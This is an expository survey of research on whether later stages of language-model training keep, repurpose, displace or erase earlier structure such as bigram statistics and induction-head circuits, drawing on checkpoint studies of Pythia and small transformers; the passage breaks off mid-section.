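# Whether later stages of transformer training build on earlier structure or overwrite it

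## What building on and overwriting mean, and how each can be detected

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, start out random. During training, the model predicts the next token at each position in a very large body of text. The loss measures how wrong each prediction was, and equals the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. An algorithm, usually some form of stochastic gradient descent, then changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

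Transformers, the architecture of most language models today, learn in a rough order during training: how common each token is, which token tends to follow which, longer patterns, and then how to continue patterns found in their own input. This order fits distributional simplicity bias, the wider tendency of neural networks to learn low-order statistics, such as averages and pairwise correlations, before higher-order ones. A stage is a stretch of training in which a model acquires one identifiable kind of prediction or internal structure. Later stages may build on what earlier ones produced or overwrite it. To find out which, researchers compare checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved at different points in training.

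Suppose the text so far is "Cabs charge two pounds per mile, as per". A unigram prediction ignores the text and gives a token that is common everywhere, such as "the". A bigram prediction uses only the last token, "per", and gives "cent". A trigram prediction uses the last two tokens, "as per", and gives "usual". These are all n-gram predictions, which use only the last n-1 tokens. An induction prediction uses the earlier "per" in the sentence and gives the token that followed it, "mile". A good model should favour "usual", but that doesn't show whether the link from "per" to "cent", which the model probably learned much earlier, is still in the model and still has any effect.

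### The parts of a transformer

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the transformer as a set of components that all add to a shared running total. Each token position has its own total, a vector called the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a vector that the model stores for that token. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Leaving aside some rescaling, the outcome at each position is a sum:

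final state = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

A last matrix, the unembedding, turns this final state into a score for every possible next token. The attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes how much weight to give each earlier position and copies a transformed version of the information there. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. The vectors the model computes while processing a particular text are called its activations.

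Elhage and colleagues also considered a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. This model uses only the current token, so it can do no better than bigram prediction. Every larger transformer also has this direct path, which seems to help with pairs that no general rule covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". The additive design therefore lets new components correct an old prediction without removing it, but does not guarantee that they will, since training can change any weight at any step.

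Induction needs two attention heads in different layers, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. In the cab example, the earlier head records at each position which token came just before it, so the stream at "mile" includes the information that "per" preceded it. The later head, called the induction head, matches the final "per" against that record, attends to "mile" and raises the probability that "mile" comes next. It cannot make this match without the earlier head's output.

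### Behaviour and structure

A model's behaviour is what it outputs, and its structure is what its weights and activations contain. The two can change independently. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves this for a two-layer network with no nonlinear steps. The network's output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁x is the activity of the hidden layer. If W₁ is replaced with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, the changes cancel and the output stays the same for every input, but the hidden activity may look quite different. When Braun and colleagues varied a network's weights at random among settings that solve the same task, its hidden activity kept changing while its output stayed the same. They could also choose a solution in which the hidden activity formed the outline of an elephant.

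Conversely, if only W₂ changes, the same hidden activity produces a different output. However, networks that had to tolerate noise in their weights could use only representations tied to the task. The proofs cover linear networks, and simulations showed the same principles in small nonlinear ones.

A steady loss during transformer training is weak evidence that the structure behind it has stayed the same. A change in output also does not show that the model has lost anything, because later layers may have stopped using an early structure whose weights have barely changed.

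### Four fates of early structure

| Fate | Meaning | What it would mean for the link from "per" to "cent" |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in use | The structure still does its original job and contributes to the output | The link still raises the score of "cent" after "per", and other components adjust the result |
| Repurposed | The components now serve a different function | The weights that carried the link now compute something else |
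| Displaced | Another mechanism decides the output wherever the two disagree | "Usual" wins after "as per", whether or not the link survives inside |
| Erased | No available test can detect the structure, including a test of how fast the model relearns it | No trace remains, and the model relearns the link no faster than it first learned it |

Building on, in its plainest sense, means that the model keeps using early structure, and overwriting means that it erases that structure. Repurposing combines the two, because the model keeps a component but loses the component's earlier function. Displacement describes only which solution determines the output when two disagree. An early solution can lose control of the output and still contribute to it. For example, a model that answers "usual" may still depend on its bigram knowledge for many other predictions.

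"Building on" also has a historical sense, in which a later stage needs an early structure in order to develop, even if the finished model doesn't use that structure. *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay in The Gradient that borrows from evolutionary biology, compares some structures in trained models to the human tailbone, which has lost its original function. Other structures can form only if certain properties are already present. An early structure might therefore be essential during a later stage and useless once that stage is over.

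### Tests that tell the fates apart

**Ablation** switches off part of a model, by setting its output to zero or to some reference value, and measures what gets worse. If a prediction gets worse, that part was necessary for it. The test needs a control, since removing almost anything might do some harm. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) ablated small sets of weights that they had linked to bigram prediction in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and in Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints. Without these weights, the models produced incoherent text that repeated a single frequent token. Ablating random sets of the same size, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect on the loss.

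An ablation that does no damage is harder to interpret, because a second route through the network may carry the same information even if the model had been using the ablated part. Damage can also mislead. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, pointed out in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that a neuron may interact strongly with the rest of the model, so shutting it off might ruin the model's French even if processing French is not the neuron's function.

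**Extracting a subnetwork** tests whether a part is sufficient, that is, whether it can do the job alone. Chang and Bergen froze a model's weights and searched for a mask, a list of which weights to keep and which to set to zero. The search minimised

mismatch with true bigram probabilities + λ × share of weights kept

where a larger λ forces a smaller subnetwork. The mask values begin as fractions between 0 and 1 and sharpen during the search until each is effectively one or the other. If the surviving weights give bigram predictions, the model contains enough to produce them.

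The search is itself a kind of training, so it can assemble a function that the model never learned. When Chang and Bergen ran it on randomly initialised models, the match with bigram predictions was weaker, but the search could still find good subnetworks, particularly after they inserted token embeddings and unembeddings from a fully trained model. Finding a subnetwork is therefore poor evidence by itself that the model learned the function. The evidence is much stronger when the match clearly beats the one at random initialisation and when ablating the same weights damages the full model, as it did in their experiments.

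**Linear probes** are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input and learn to predict some property, such as the part of speech of the current token. If a probe succeeds, the information is available, but *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that this is different from the model using it. The information may be left over from an earlier computation and have no effect on any later layer. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a probe more complex than the network may also extract information that the network's own layers could never use. This makes bigrams hard to test for, because a probe that can read the current token could itself learn which token usually follows. Researchers therefore train a second probe on randomly assigned labels to see how much of the accuracy comes from the probe's own capacity to learn.

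A probe can fail even when training has not erased the information, which may be in another layer or in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports that people have often taken low accuracy to mean that a property is absent, and Barez and colleagues list that inference among the inappropriate uses of probes. The directions in which a model encodes information also drift during training, so a probe that worked at step 1,000 may fail at step 100,000 only because the encoding has rotated. A fair comparison therefore requires training a new probe at each checkpoint.

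Researchers can get some causal evidence from a probe by deleting the direction it found from the activations and checking whether the output changes. A change suggests that the model was using the information, provided the deletion removed nothing else. If the output stays the same, redundancy is again a possible explanation.

**Swapping weights between checkpoints** shows where in the network a change happened. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on short sequences, each with two labeled images of handwritten characters followed by a third image to label. The third image always belonged to the same class as one of the first two, so the network could either copy the label from the sequence or recall it from training. Copying the label is a form of in-context learning,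 which means doing a task from examples in the input without any change to the weights.

To test directly for displacement, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the sequence so that the two methods, which normally agree, would give different answers. At first the network's answers followed the sequence, and much later they followed what it had memorised. To find the source of the switch, they replaced the second layer at each checkpoint with the one from the end of training. Apart from an initial period, this changed behaviour little. When they instead held the first layer fixed from some checkpoint onwards, behaviour stopped changing. The switch therefore came from the first layer, and the new strategy reused the second layer from the old one.

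A swap that works is strong evidence that the old and new parts are compatible. A failed swap is harder to interpret, as the algebra of Braun and colleagues shows. Combining W₂ from one solution with QW₁ from another gives a network that computes W₂QW₁, which is generally wrong even though both original networks were right. A swap can therefore fail when each part has kept its function but the two are no longer compatible.

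**Speed of relearning** can reveal traces of earlier learning that other tests miss. The experimenter retrains the model on material it appears to have forgotten, such as a language it once handled, and counts the steps it needs to recover. Relearning faster than the first time is called savings. Savings may come from a surviving trace, but they may also come from general skills the model gained through longer training. The right comparison is with a model that has had as much training but never saw the material. Earlier training also sometimes makes a network slower to learn anything new, which could hide a real trace. A conclusion that something was erased therefore depends on the tests used, and a more sensitive test may overturn it.

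### Why finished models cannot settle the question

Ablation, extraction and probing all work on a single set of weights, and most studies use the final one. But whether a model built on its early structure depends on its weights at two or more points in training. The final weights may not show whether a bigram mechanism has survived since the first few thousand steps or whether the model lost an earlier one and formed another later.

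In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should ask why a model developed a behaviour, in addition to how the finished model produces it. They regard models as "snapshots of time-evolving processes". One of their examples concerns neurons in image classifiers that respond mainly to one class of picture. Removing these neurons from a finished network does little harm, although they once looked like natural building blocks of the classifier.

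In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied neurons that respond more strongly to one class of image than to others. In a ResNet-50, a standard image network, these neurons became common in the early and middle layers during the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then became less common without disappearing. Ablating them reduced accuracy more in those first epochs than it did later. The researchers then added a penalty that discouraged selectivity. Applying it from the start made the final network significantly less accurate, while applying it only from epoch 5 left final accuracy about the same as with no penalty. Ablating these neurons only in the finished network would have made them seem unimportant and missed their role in training. How they help is still unknown, and the result comes from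 image classification, so it shows what can happen in a neural network but not how often it happens in language models.

The model at the start of training is also an important baseline, because structure that already exists at step zero is not something a later stage preserved. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examined sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features. High interpretability scores for those features can reflect simple statistics of the data, or properties the architecture has before any training.

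Checkpoints also show when structures and abilities appear. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear together or in quick succession. Saphra and her co-workers saw an internal syntactic structure form in one language model just before the model improved sharply at difficult grammar. Timing alone could be a coincidence, but Biderman and colleagues report that the researchers then changed when the structure formed and confirmed that it caused the improvement.

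Evidence of this kind is hard to get for the largest models. Companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, Saphra told Quanta Magazine, and multiple training runs of a large model are even rarer. Chance events early in training can make otherwise identical models develop differently, so a single run cannot show whether what happened to a structure was typical or accidental.

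## The order in which language models learn token statistics

To follow the order of learning, researchers count sequences in the training text, build an n-gram model from the counts and compare its predictions with those of each checkpoint. A common measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

Here q(x) is the n-gram model's probability for token x, p(x) is the language model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match.

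Chang and Bergen used this measure in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021). Their models' predictions came closest to the unigram distribution early in training, then closest to the bigram distribution, and later moved away from both. Bigram divergence was already falling while the models learned unigram frequencies, but this is weak evidence of bigram learning because the two distributions overlap, so a model that learns only unigram frequencies also gets closer to the bigram distribution. Bigram divergence reached its minimum after the unigram stage, which is better evidence. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports that Pythia's predictions similarly moved toward these distributions and then away from them.

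### The same order in three architectures

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints. Most came from the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and from open retrainings of GPT-2. The researchers also trained six Pythia-style transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models, all small, on the same text in the same order. Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using standard attention heads.

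Michaelov and colleagues tested about 117,000 words, each in a web sentence that did not occur in the training data. They compared the log-probability the model gave each word with three simple predictors: unigram probability, n-gram probability for n up to 5, and semantic similarity. If an n-gram never occurred in the training text, they used a shorter one and multiplied its probability by 0.4. They measured semantic similarity as the closeness of the word's embedding to the average embedding of the words before it.

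The correlation with unigrams peaked first, followed by the correlations with longer n-grams in order of length. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, especially in larger models. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of the small models of all three architectures correlated with one another at 0.93 or more at every step compared, so the order is unlikely to depend on attention heads.

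Michaelov and colleagues call this pattern overfitting to n-grams of increasing n. Here, overfitting means that the model's predictions resemble those of an n-gram model more closely partway through training than later. At the unigram peak, for example, a model gives "the" a high probability almost everywhere, even after "Barack", which it rarely follows. This differs from the usual meaning of overfitting, which is that a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new text.

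To separate the three predictors, the researchers fitted a linear regression at every checkpoint:

log p(word | context) ≈ b₀ + b₁ × log unigram probability + b₂ × log 5-gram probability + b₃ × similarity

At first b₁ rose sharply, while b₂ stayed near or slightly below zero. Then b₁ fell and b₂ rose, and finally both levelled off. The larger Pythia models generally went through these changes in fewer steps than the smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models took more steps than the smaller one.

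At the unigram peak, when the models' output reflected little more than word frequency, the regression explained 86% to 98% of the variance in their log-probabilities, depending on the model. The fit then dropped sharply but stayed at 50% or above, even in the largest models. These figures are averages over many words, so a good overall fit can hide contexts in which the regression predicts the model's output poorly.

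b₁ stayed above zero even late in training, meaning that the models still gave common words more probability than the 5-gram estimate and similarity could account for. This might be left over from the early unigram solution. However, 5-gram counts are unreliable for rare sequences, so a good predictor might give word frequency some extra weight whatever its training history.

### Frequency information after the unigram stage

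A model may still encode unigram frequencies after its output has moved away from them. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) studied two Pythia models in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. The output came closest to the unigram distribution at step 256 of 143,000 in the 410-million-parameter model and at step 128 in the 1-billion-parameter model. It then moved away, but linear probes trained afresh at each checkpoint could still recover unigram log-probability from the activations. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that a single direction encoding unigram frequencies forms within a few thousand steps in Pythia, and that the released Llama, Qwen and Gemma models also have one.

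Wang and colleagues also measured how sensitive the loss was to the direction each probe had found, compared with random directions and with probes trained on random labels. In one early layer of the larger model, this sensitivity peaked early, dropped, then rose again and ended high. They caution that sensitivity does not show that the model relies on the information. Still, the probes rule out erasure of the frequency information itself. It is less clear whether the original mechanism survives, because later training could have replaced it.

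### Agreement between training runs

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, divided training into phases by measuring the KL divergence between the predictions of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. Until about step 16, all the models gave nearly uniform predictions. Between steps 16 and 256, their predictions became much more alike as they approached the unigram distribution. From step 256 to about step 2,000, the predictions became less alike, although each model's loss kept falling. After that, the larger models' predictions slowly became more alike again, at about the time in-context learning improved.

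Runs that share a unigram stage can therefore begin using context in different ways. Similarity between runs also varied greatly by word, which the averages don't show. Predictions of frequent words and function words, such as "the" and "of", became fairly similar across runs, while predictions of infrequent words became less alike than they were before training. The learning rate was also rising during the early steps, as is usual, and Fehlauer and colleagues note that this may have affected the boundaries between stages.

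### Stages LM1 to LM5 in a small transformer

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for stage boundaries without deciding in advance which skills to track. Their language model had about 3 million parameters, with two attention layers and no MLP layers. They followed the local learning coefficient (λ), which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights.

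Suppose that w* is a setting of the weights at which the loss has a local minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of all nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks approximately as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

leaving aside a possible logarithmic factor. If the loss rises with the square of one weight, the allowed range of that weight is proportional to ε^(1/2), and the weight adds 1/2 to λ. If the loss rises with the fourth power, the range is proportional to ε^(1/4), and the weight adds 1/4. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing. In these simple cases, λ works like a count of the weights in use, with partial credit for those that matter less. A higher value indicates a more complex solution.

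For a real network, Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ by sampling:

estimated λ = nβ × [average loss at sampled weights near w* − loss at w*]

Here n is the number of data samples and β is a constant that sets how strongly the loss guides the sampling. The sampler takes small, noisy steps, and a penalty keeps it close to w*. The estimate is low if the sampler easily reaches nearby weights with low loss. Strictly, λ is defined only at a local minimum, and a mid-training checkpoint is usually not at one. The estimates were stable anyway, but the theory does not yet explain why.

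The researchers placed a boundary wherever the smoothed curve of λ against the logarithm of training time went flat. Their reason comes from Bayesian statistics, which favours regions of weights with a low value of

n × loss + λ log n

With little data, a simple region can win despite a higher loss. As n grows, the loss matters more, and the preferred region can switch suddenly to a more complex one with lower loss. A flat stretch in λ may therefore mark a pause between two such switches. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, so this argument motivates the method but does not prove that it finds real stages. The support comes from what else changed in each one:

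| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in λ | What developed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigram prediction |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of token positions; common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
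| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

At the end of LM1, the model's predictions had a KL divergence of only about 0.3 nats from the true bigram distribution. Either the direct path from embedding to unembedding or an attention head that attends to the current token could produce such predictions, so the match does not show which weights are responsible.

During LM2 the model began to depend on its positional embeddings, vectors that mark each token's position in the text. Setting them to zero barely changed the loss in LM1 but raised it from LM2 onwards. The model also became much better at predicting common token sequences, such as the pieces "L", "in" and "ux" that make up "Linux".

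The future induction heads also began to compose with the future previous-token heads in LM2. Two heads compose when the later one reads from the part of the residual stream that the earlier one writes to. Hoogland and colleagues measured this from the weights alone:

composition score = ‖MW‖ / (‖M‖ × ‖W‖)

The earlier head writes through the matrix W, the matrix M determines where the later head attends, and ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a matrix. The score is high when the later head is sensitive to what the earlier one writes. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of induction were in place before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns, although a few first-layer heads were already attending slightly more to the previous token.

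A connection that formed while the model was learning common sequences later became part of the induction mechanism, which is early evidence that later stages build on earlier structure. It does not show that induction needed bigram or n-gram prediction to develop, since both could have formed independently during the same steps. A stronger test would be to block the early connection and check whether induction still appeared on time.

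LM3 is harder to interpret because λ fell while the loss fell slightly, so the solution apparently became simpler as it improved. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may be involved, but they did not identify a structure that the model simplified or removed.

All five training runs they examined went through LM1 to LM4, but three of the five split LM5 into further stages. The boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for calling the curve flat. The list has no separate unigram stage, although comparisons of outputs find one in other models. The list is also incomplete. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) returned to the same 3-million-parameter model and measured how changes in each attention head's weights affected different kinds of token. They found a structure for counting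 spaces and line breaks that the earlier study had missed. Such local changes can be hard to see in a single coefficient for the whole model, and a refined version for single heads shows more detail.

### Which training texts move a model towards its final weights

If a model learns simple statistics before complex ones, easy texts might be expected to matter most at first and difficult texts later. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, found a different pattern. They scored each update by how much closer it brought the weights to those of the finished model:

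contribution = ‖θ* − θₜ‖² − ‖θ* − θₜ₊₁‖² = 2Δₜ · (θ* − θₜ) − ‖Δₜ‖²

θₜ is the model's weights at step t, θ* is its final weights and Δₜ is the update. An update scores well if it points towards the final weights and is not so large that it overshoots. The researchers then estimated how much each training text added to the score, using 154 checkpoints from each of 18 Pythia configurations.

Texts were sorted into five equal groups by how hard they were for the finished 12-billion-parameter model to predict. Early and late in training, each group contributed about 20%. In the middle, the hardest group's share rose to about 25% and the easiest group's fell to about 15%. Difficult texts therefore contributed most in mid-training, which contradicts a simple progression from easy to hard. This is consistent with the order of n-gram learning, because difficult texts also contain common words and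 word pairs from which a model can learn simple statistics.

Among the texts that contributed most to the model's progress, literary texts were relatively more prominent early in training, and science and computing texts became more prominent later. Nishida and colleagues found this shift when they measured progress by distance to the final weights, but not consistently when they scored texts by their effect on the loss for a chosen subject.

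In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average text contributed most to the movement towards the final weights at around step 40,000, long after the unigram stage. Before about step 70,000, about 1% of texts or fewer pushed the weights away from their final values, compared with 8% to 10% near the end of training. Much of the movement towards the final weights came after the model had learned the earliest statistics, so later training had plenty of opportunity to overwrite them. But the distance between weights is a poor guide to whether it did, because even a small change can disable a mechanism.

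The estimates are also least reliable early in training, when this question matters most. For the smallest model, the correlation between approximate and exact scores was 0.62 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, compared with 0.95 after step 100,000. Both kinds of score assume plain stochastic gradient descent, while Pythia's training used an optimiser that also takes earlier updates into account. The study did not include retraining any model with its texts in a different order, so it cannot show that giving a model difficult texts in mid-training would improve it.

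## Why simple statistics are learned first

Image networks also learn low-order statistics first. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt named this tendency distributional simplicity bias in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2023). They conjectured that it affects any network that learns to classify its inputs by stochastic gradient descent.

The order of a statistic is the number of variables it multiplies together. In photographs, the variables are the brightnesses of individual pixels. The mean is first-order and gives each pixel's average brightness. The covariance is second-order and shows whether two pixels tend to be bright together:

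cov(a, b) = average of (a − mean of a) × (b − mean of b)

Third-order statistics are averages of the product of three pixel values, and higher orders multiply more pixels together. Statisticians call these averages moments. Edges, which make most objects recognisable, depend on moments of third order or higher.

### The moments of a text

Tokens are not numbers, so it is not obvious what the mean of a text would be. Belrose, Pope and colleagues, in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, write each token as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the token. In a language with only three tokens, the vectors are

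per = (1, 0, 0)  cent = (0, 1, 0)  mile = (0, 0, 1)

Suppose half the tokens in a long text are "per", 30% are "cent" and 20% are "mile". If each token is represented as a one-hot vector, the mean of all the vectors is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which is the list of unigram frequencies.

For pairs, multiply every entry of one token's vector by every entry of the next token's vector. Of the nine products, only the one for the pair that actually occurs equals 1. Averaging over the whole text gives the cross-moment of adjacent tokens, which might look like this:

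| Current token | Next is "per" | Next is "cent" | Next is "mile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| per | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| cent | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| mile | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

This is the bigram table. Dividing a row by its total gives the probability of each next token. After "per", the next token is "cent" with probability 0.3/0.5, or 60%, and "mile" with probability 40%. The covariance is the pair's frequency minus the frequency expected from the unigram frequencies alone. For "per" followed by "cent", it is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the pair occurs more often than chance would predict.

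Products of three vectors give trigram frequencies in the same way. Belrose and colleagues proved that, in general, every moment of one-hot text is the frequency of some combination of tokens at particular positions, not necessarily adjacent, and that every such frequency is a moment. They also proved that if two bodies of text have the same n-gram frequencies up to some order, their embeddings have the same moments up to that order. Learning unigrams, then bigrams, then trigrams is therefore the text version of learning the mean, then the covariance, then third-order statistics.

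### Reasons for the order

Refinetti and colleagues worked out the mathematics for a single artificial neuron that separates two classes of points. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so its boundary between the classes is always a straight line. Expanding the equations of training term by term gives a series of solutions that the neuron approaches in turn:

- w ∝ m, where w is the list of weights and m is the difference between the means of the two classes
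- w ∝ C⁻¹m, where C is the covariance within the classes
- the same weights with a correction that depends on fourth-order statistics

The neuron has only one set of weights, so learning a new solution overwrites the old one. The later solution, C⁻¹m, still depends on m, the statistic behind the early weights. A larger network has room to keep both solutions.

For larger networks, Belrose and colleagues offer a less exact argument. With a single input x, the average loss is approximately

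loss at the mean + (1/2) × L″ × variance + (1/6) × L‴ × third moment + …

where L″ and L‴ are the second and third derivatives of the loss at the mean. The fractions shrink quickly, and the moments also tend to shrink if the inputs lie between 0 and 1. Low-order terms should therefore dominate at the start, provided the derivatives are not unusually large. As training changes the derivatives, higher-order terms can start to matter.

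High-order statistics also take more data to detect. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models, from easy to hard* (Bardone, Merger and Goldt, 2026) proves this for a simplified version of the models that generate images by learning to remove noise. With d inputs, the simplified model needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d to find a pattern in pairwise statistics, but at least about d³ examples to find one visible only in fourth-order statistics. For d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 examples compared with a million.

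The network can also learn the fourth-order pattern from only about d examples if that pattern is correlated with the pairwise one. This suggests a way for later learning to build on earlier learning, since learning a simple pattern can help the network find a related complex one.

Nested rules in language may have a similar effect. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a transformer trained on strings from an artificial grammar. The time to learn rules at level ℓ grew roughly as m^(ℓ+1), where m is the number of ways the grammar can write out each symbol. Each deeper level took about m times as long to learn as the one before.

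### Training on simplified copies

To test their conjecture on full-sized networks, Refinetti and colleagues made simplified copies, or clones, of CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For the simplest clone, they drew each class's images from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the photographs in that class. A Gaussian has no further structure, so these images contained none of the photographs' higher-order information. Two other clones came from image generators and looked increasingly realistic. They trained a ResNet18 image network on each clone, starting from the same weights each time, and tested it on real photographs.

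For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on Gaussian images classified real photographs as well as a network trained on the photographs themselves. Networks trained on the generated clones did so for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. So for the first 50 steps, nothing in the photographs beyond the mean and covariance of each class improved accuracy. A ResNet18 that had already trained on another large photograph collection learned in the same order, only faster, which suggests that the order doesn't depend on starting from random weights. Bardone and colleagues found the same pattern in an image generator, which for about the first 1,000 steps removed noise equally well from Gaussian copies and real images.

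The clones could not add statistical structure one order at a time, because no distribution has third-order structure without also having higher-order structure. The generated images probably also differed from the photographs in their third- and fourth-order statistics, yet networks trained on them kept up long after the network trained on the Gaussian clone fell behind. Refinetti and colleagues infer that only part of the higher-order structure matters at that point in training.

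### Editing and deleting statistics

Training on clones shows what a network has learned by a given step, but not what happens to that learning later. Belrose and colleagues instead trained networks on real data and tested their checkpoints on altered data. They reasoned that if a network relies only on low-order statistics, it should assign an image of one class to another class when the image is given that other class's low-order statistics. Deleting all higher-order information should also not hurt the network's performance.

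For the edits they used optimal transport, a method of turning one distribution into another while moving each example as little as possible. To give images of class P the mean and covariance of class Q, they changed each image x to

T(x) = A(x − m_P) + m_Q

Here m_P and m_Q are the class means, and the matrix A stretches the images so that their covariance matches that of the target class. A milder edit changed only the range of values at each pixel. A dog image edited this way to match the goldfish class still looked like a dog, but with reddish fur.

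A network unaffected by the edits would almost never choose the new class, and random guessing would pick it 10% of the time. On CIFAR10, every network chose the new class well over 10% of the time early in training. ConvNeXt, a modern design, passed 40% at about step 1,000 of 65,536 on images with edited means and covariances.

The deletion tests used images that were as random as possible apart from the statistics being kept. Accuracy on images that kept only first-order statistics peaked early, and accuracy on images that also kept the covariance peaked later and higher. Some networks briefly did better on images made of independent random pixels than on real photographs. Later in training, the networks lost much of their accuracy on the generated images, often falling below chance. The loss was small for handwritten digits, whose generated versions look like digits even when they keep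 only low-order statistics.

The equivalent for language is text in which each token depends only on the one before it. Belrose and colleagues generated such bigram text from the frequencies in Pythia's own training data, along with unigram text, in which every token is independent. As training went on, Pythia's loss on both kinds of text

- fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for unigram text
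- rose until about step 1,000
- fell again, although in smaller models it rose once more late in training.

On trigram text, the loss flattened for a while but did not rise. Changing the random seed made very little difference.

### What the lost ability shows

Belrose and colleagues speculate that the cause is a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning destroys old learning. They suggest that more sophisticated features eventually displace the n-gram ones, and that larger models have enough capacity to keep both. However, the loss curves are evidence only that the n-gram features are displaced, not that they are destroyed.

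A model can keep all its bigram knowledge and still get worse on bigram text. Suppose "as per" occurs in such text, where the next token depends only on "per" and is therefore often "cent". An early model that uses only "per" might give "cent" a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.7 when "cent" follows. Once the model has learned "as per usual", it might give "cent" only 2% here, for a loss of 3.9. The model has become better at real text and worse at bigram text, whether or not it has kept the link from "per" to "cent". Edited photographs pose the same problem, because a picture of a dog in goldfish colours contains evidence for both classes, and a trained network may give more weight to shape.

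The timing is also evidence against forgetting as the cause of the first rise. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026), citing results from Michaelov and colleagues, notes that the correlation between Pythia's predictions and bigram probabilities on real text peaked at around step 1,000. The loss on bigram text stopped rising at about the same step. The models had probably begun to combine bigrams with longer patterns, which are misleading in bigram text. The comparison is imperfect because correlation doesn't measure how confident the predictions are.

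The later recovery seems to involve in-context learning. After step 8,000, the largest Pythia model did better near the end of a bigram sequence than near its start, as if it had learned the sequence's statistics from the preceding tokens. But most possible token pairs appear at most once in a sequence of about 2,000 tokens, so the model could not learn their probabilities from the sequence alone. It probably also used bigram knowledge stored in its weights, which may or may not date from early training.

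In a simpler network, learning something complex strengthened the earlier structure. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to output two properties of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned the easy property almost at once, and that property came to account for more of the variation in its activations while the network was learning the hard one. However, the network had to output both properties throughout, so training favored keeping the first. Training gives a language model less incentive to keep a bigram link where longer context makes it redundant.

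### Interactions among growing numbers of tokens

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, tested transformers on simplified text and did not report a rise in loss like the one on bigram text. Counting n-grams becomes impractical for long sequences, so they built text models whose design limits how many tokens can interact. Each layer combines tokens using fixed attention weights, and between layers the model squares the results. Squaring is what creates interactions: in (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², the middle term depends on both tokens together. With n layers, the limit is

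largest number of interacting tokens = 2^(n−1) + 1

Models with two, four and six layers allowed interactions among up to 3, 9 and 33 tokens, respectively. Each clone consisted of passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, in which tokens had been repeatedly replaced with samples from one of these models. One passage from the three-token clone reads "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

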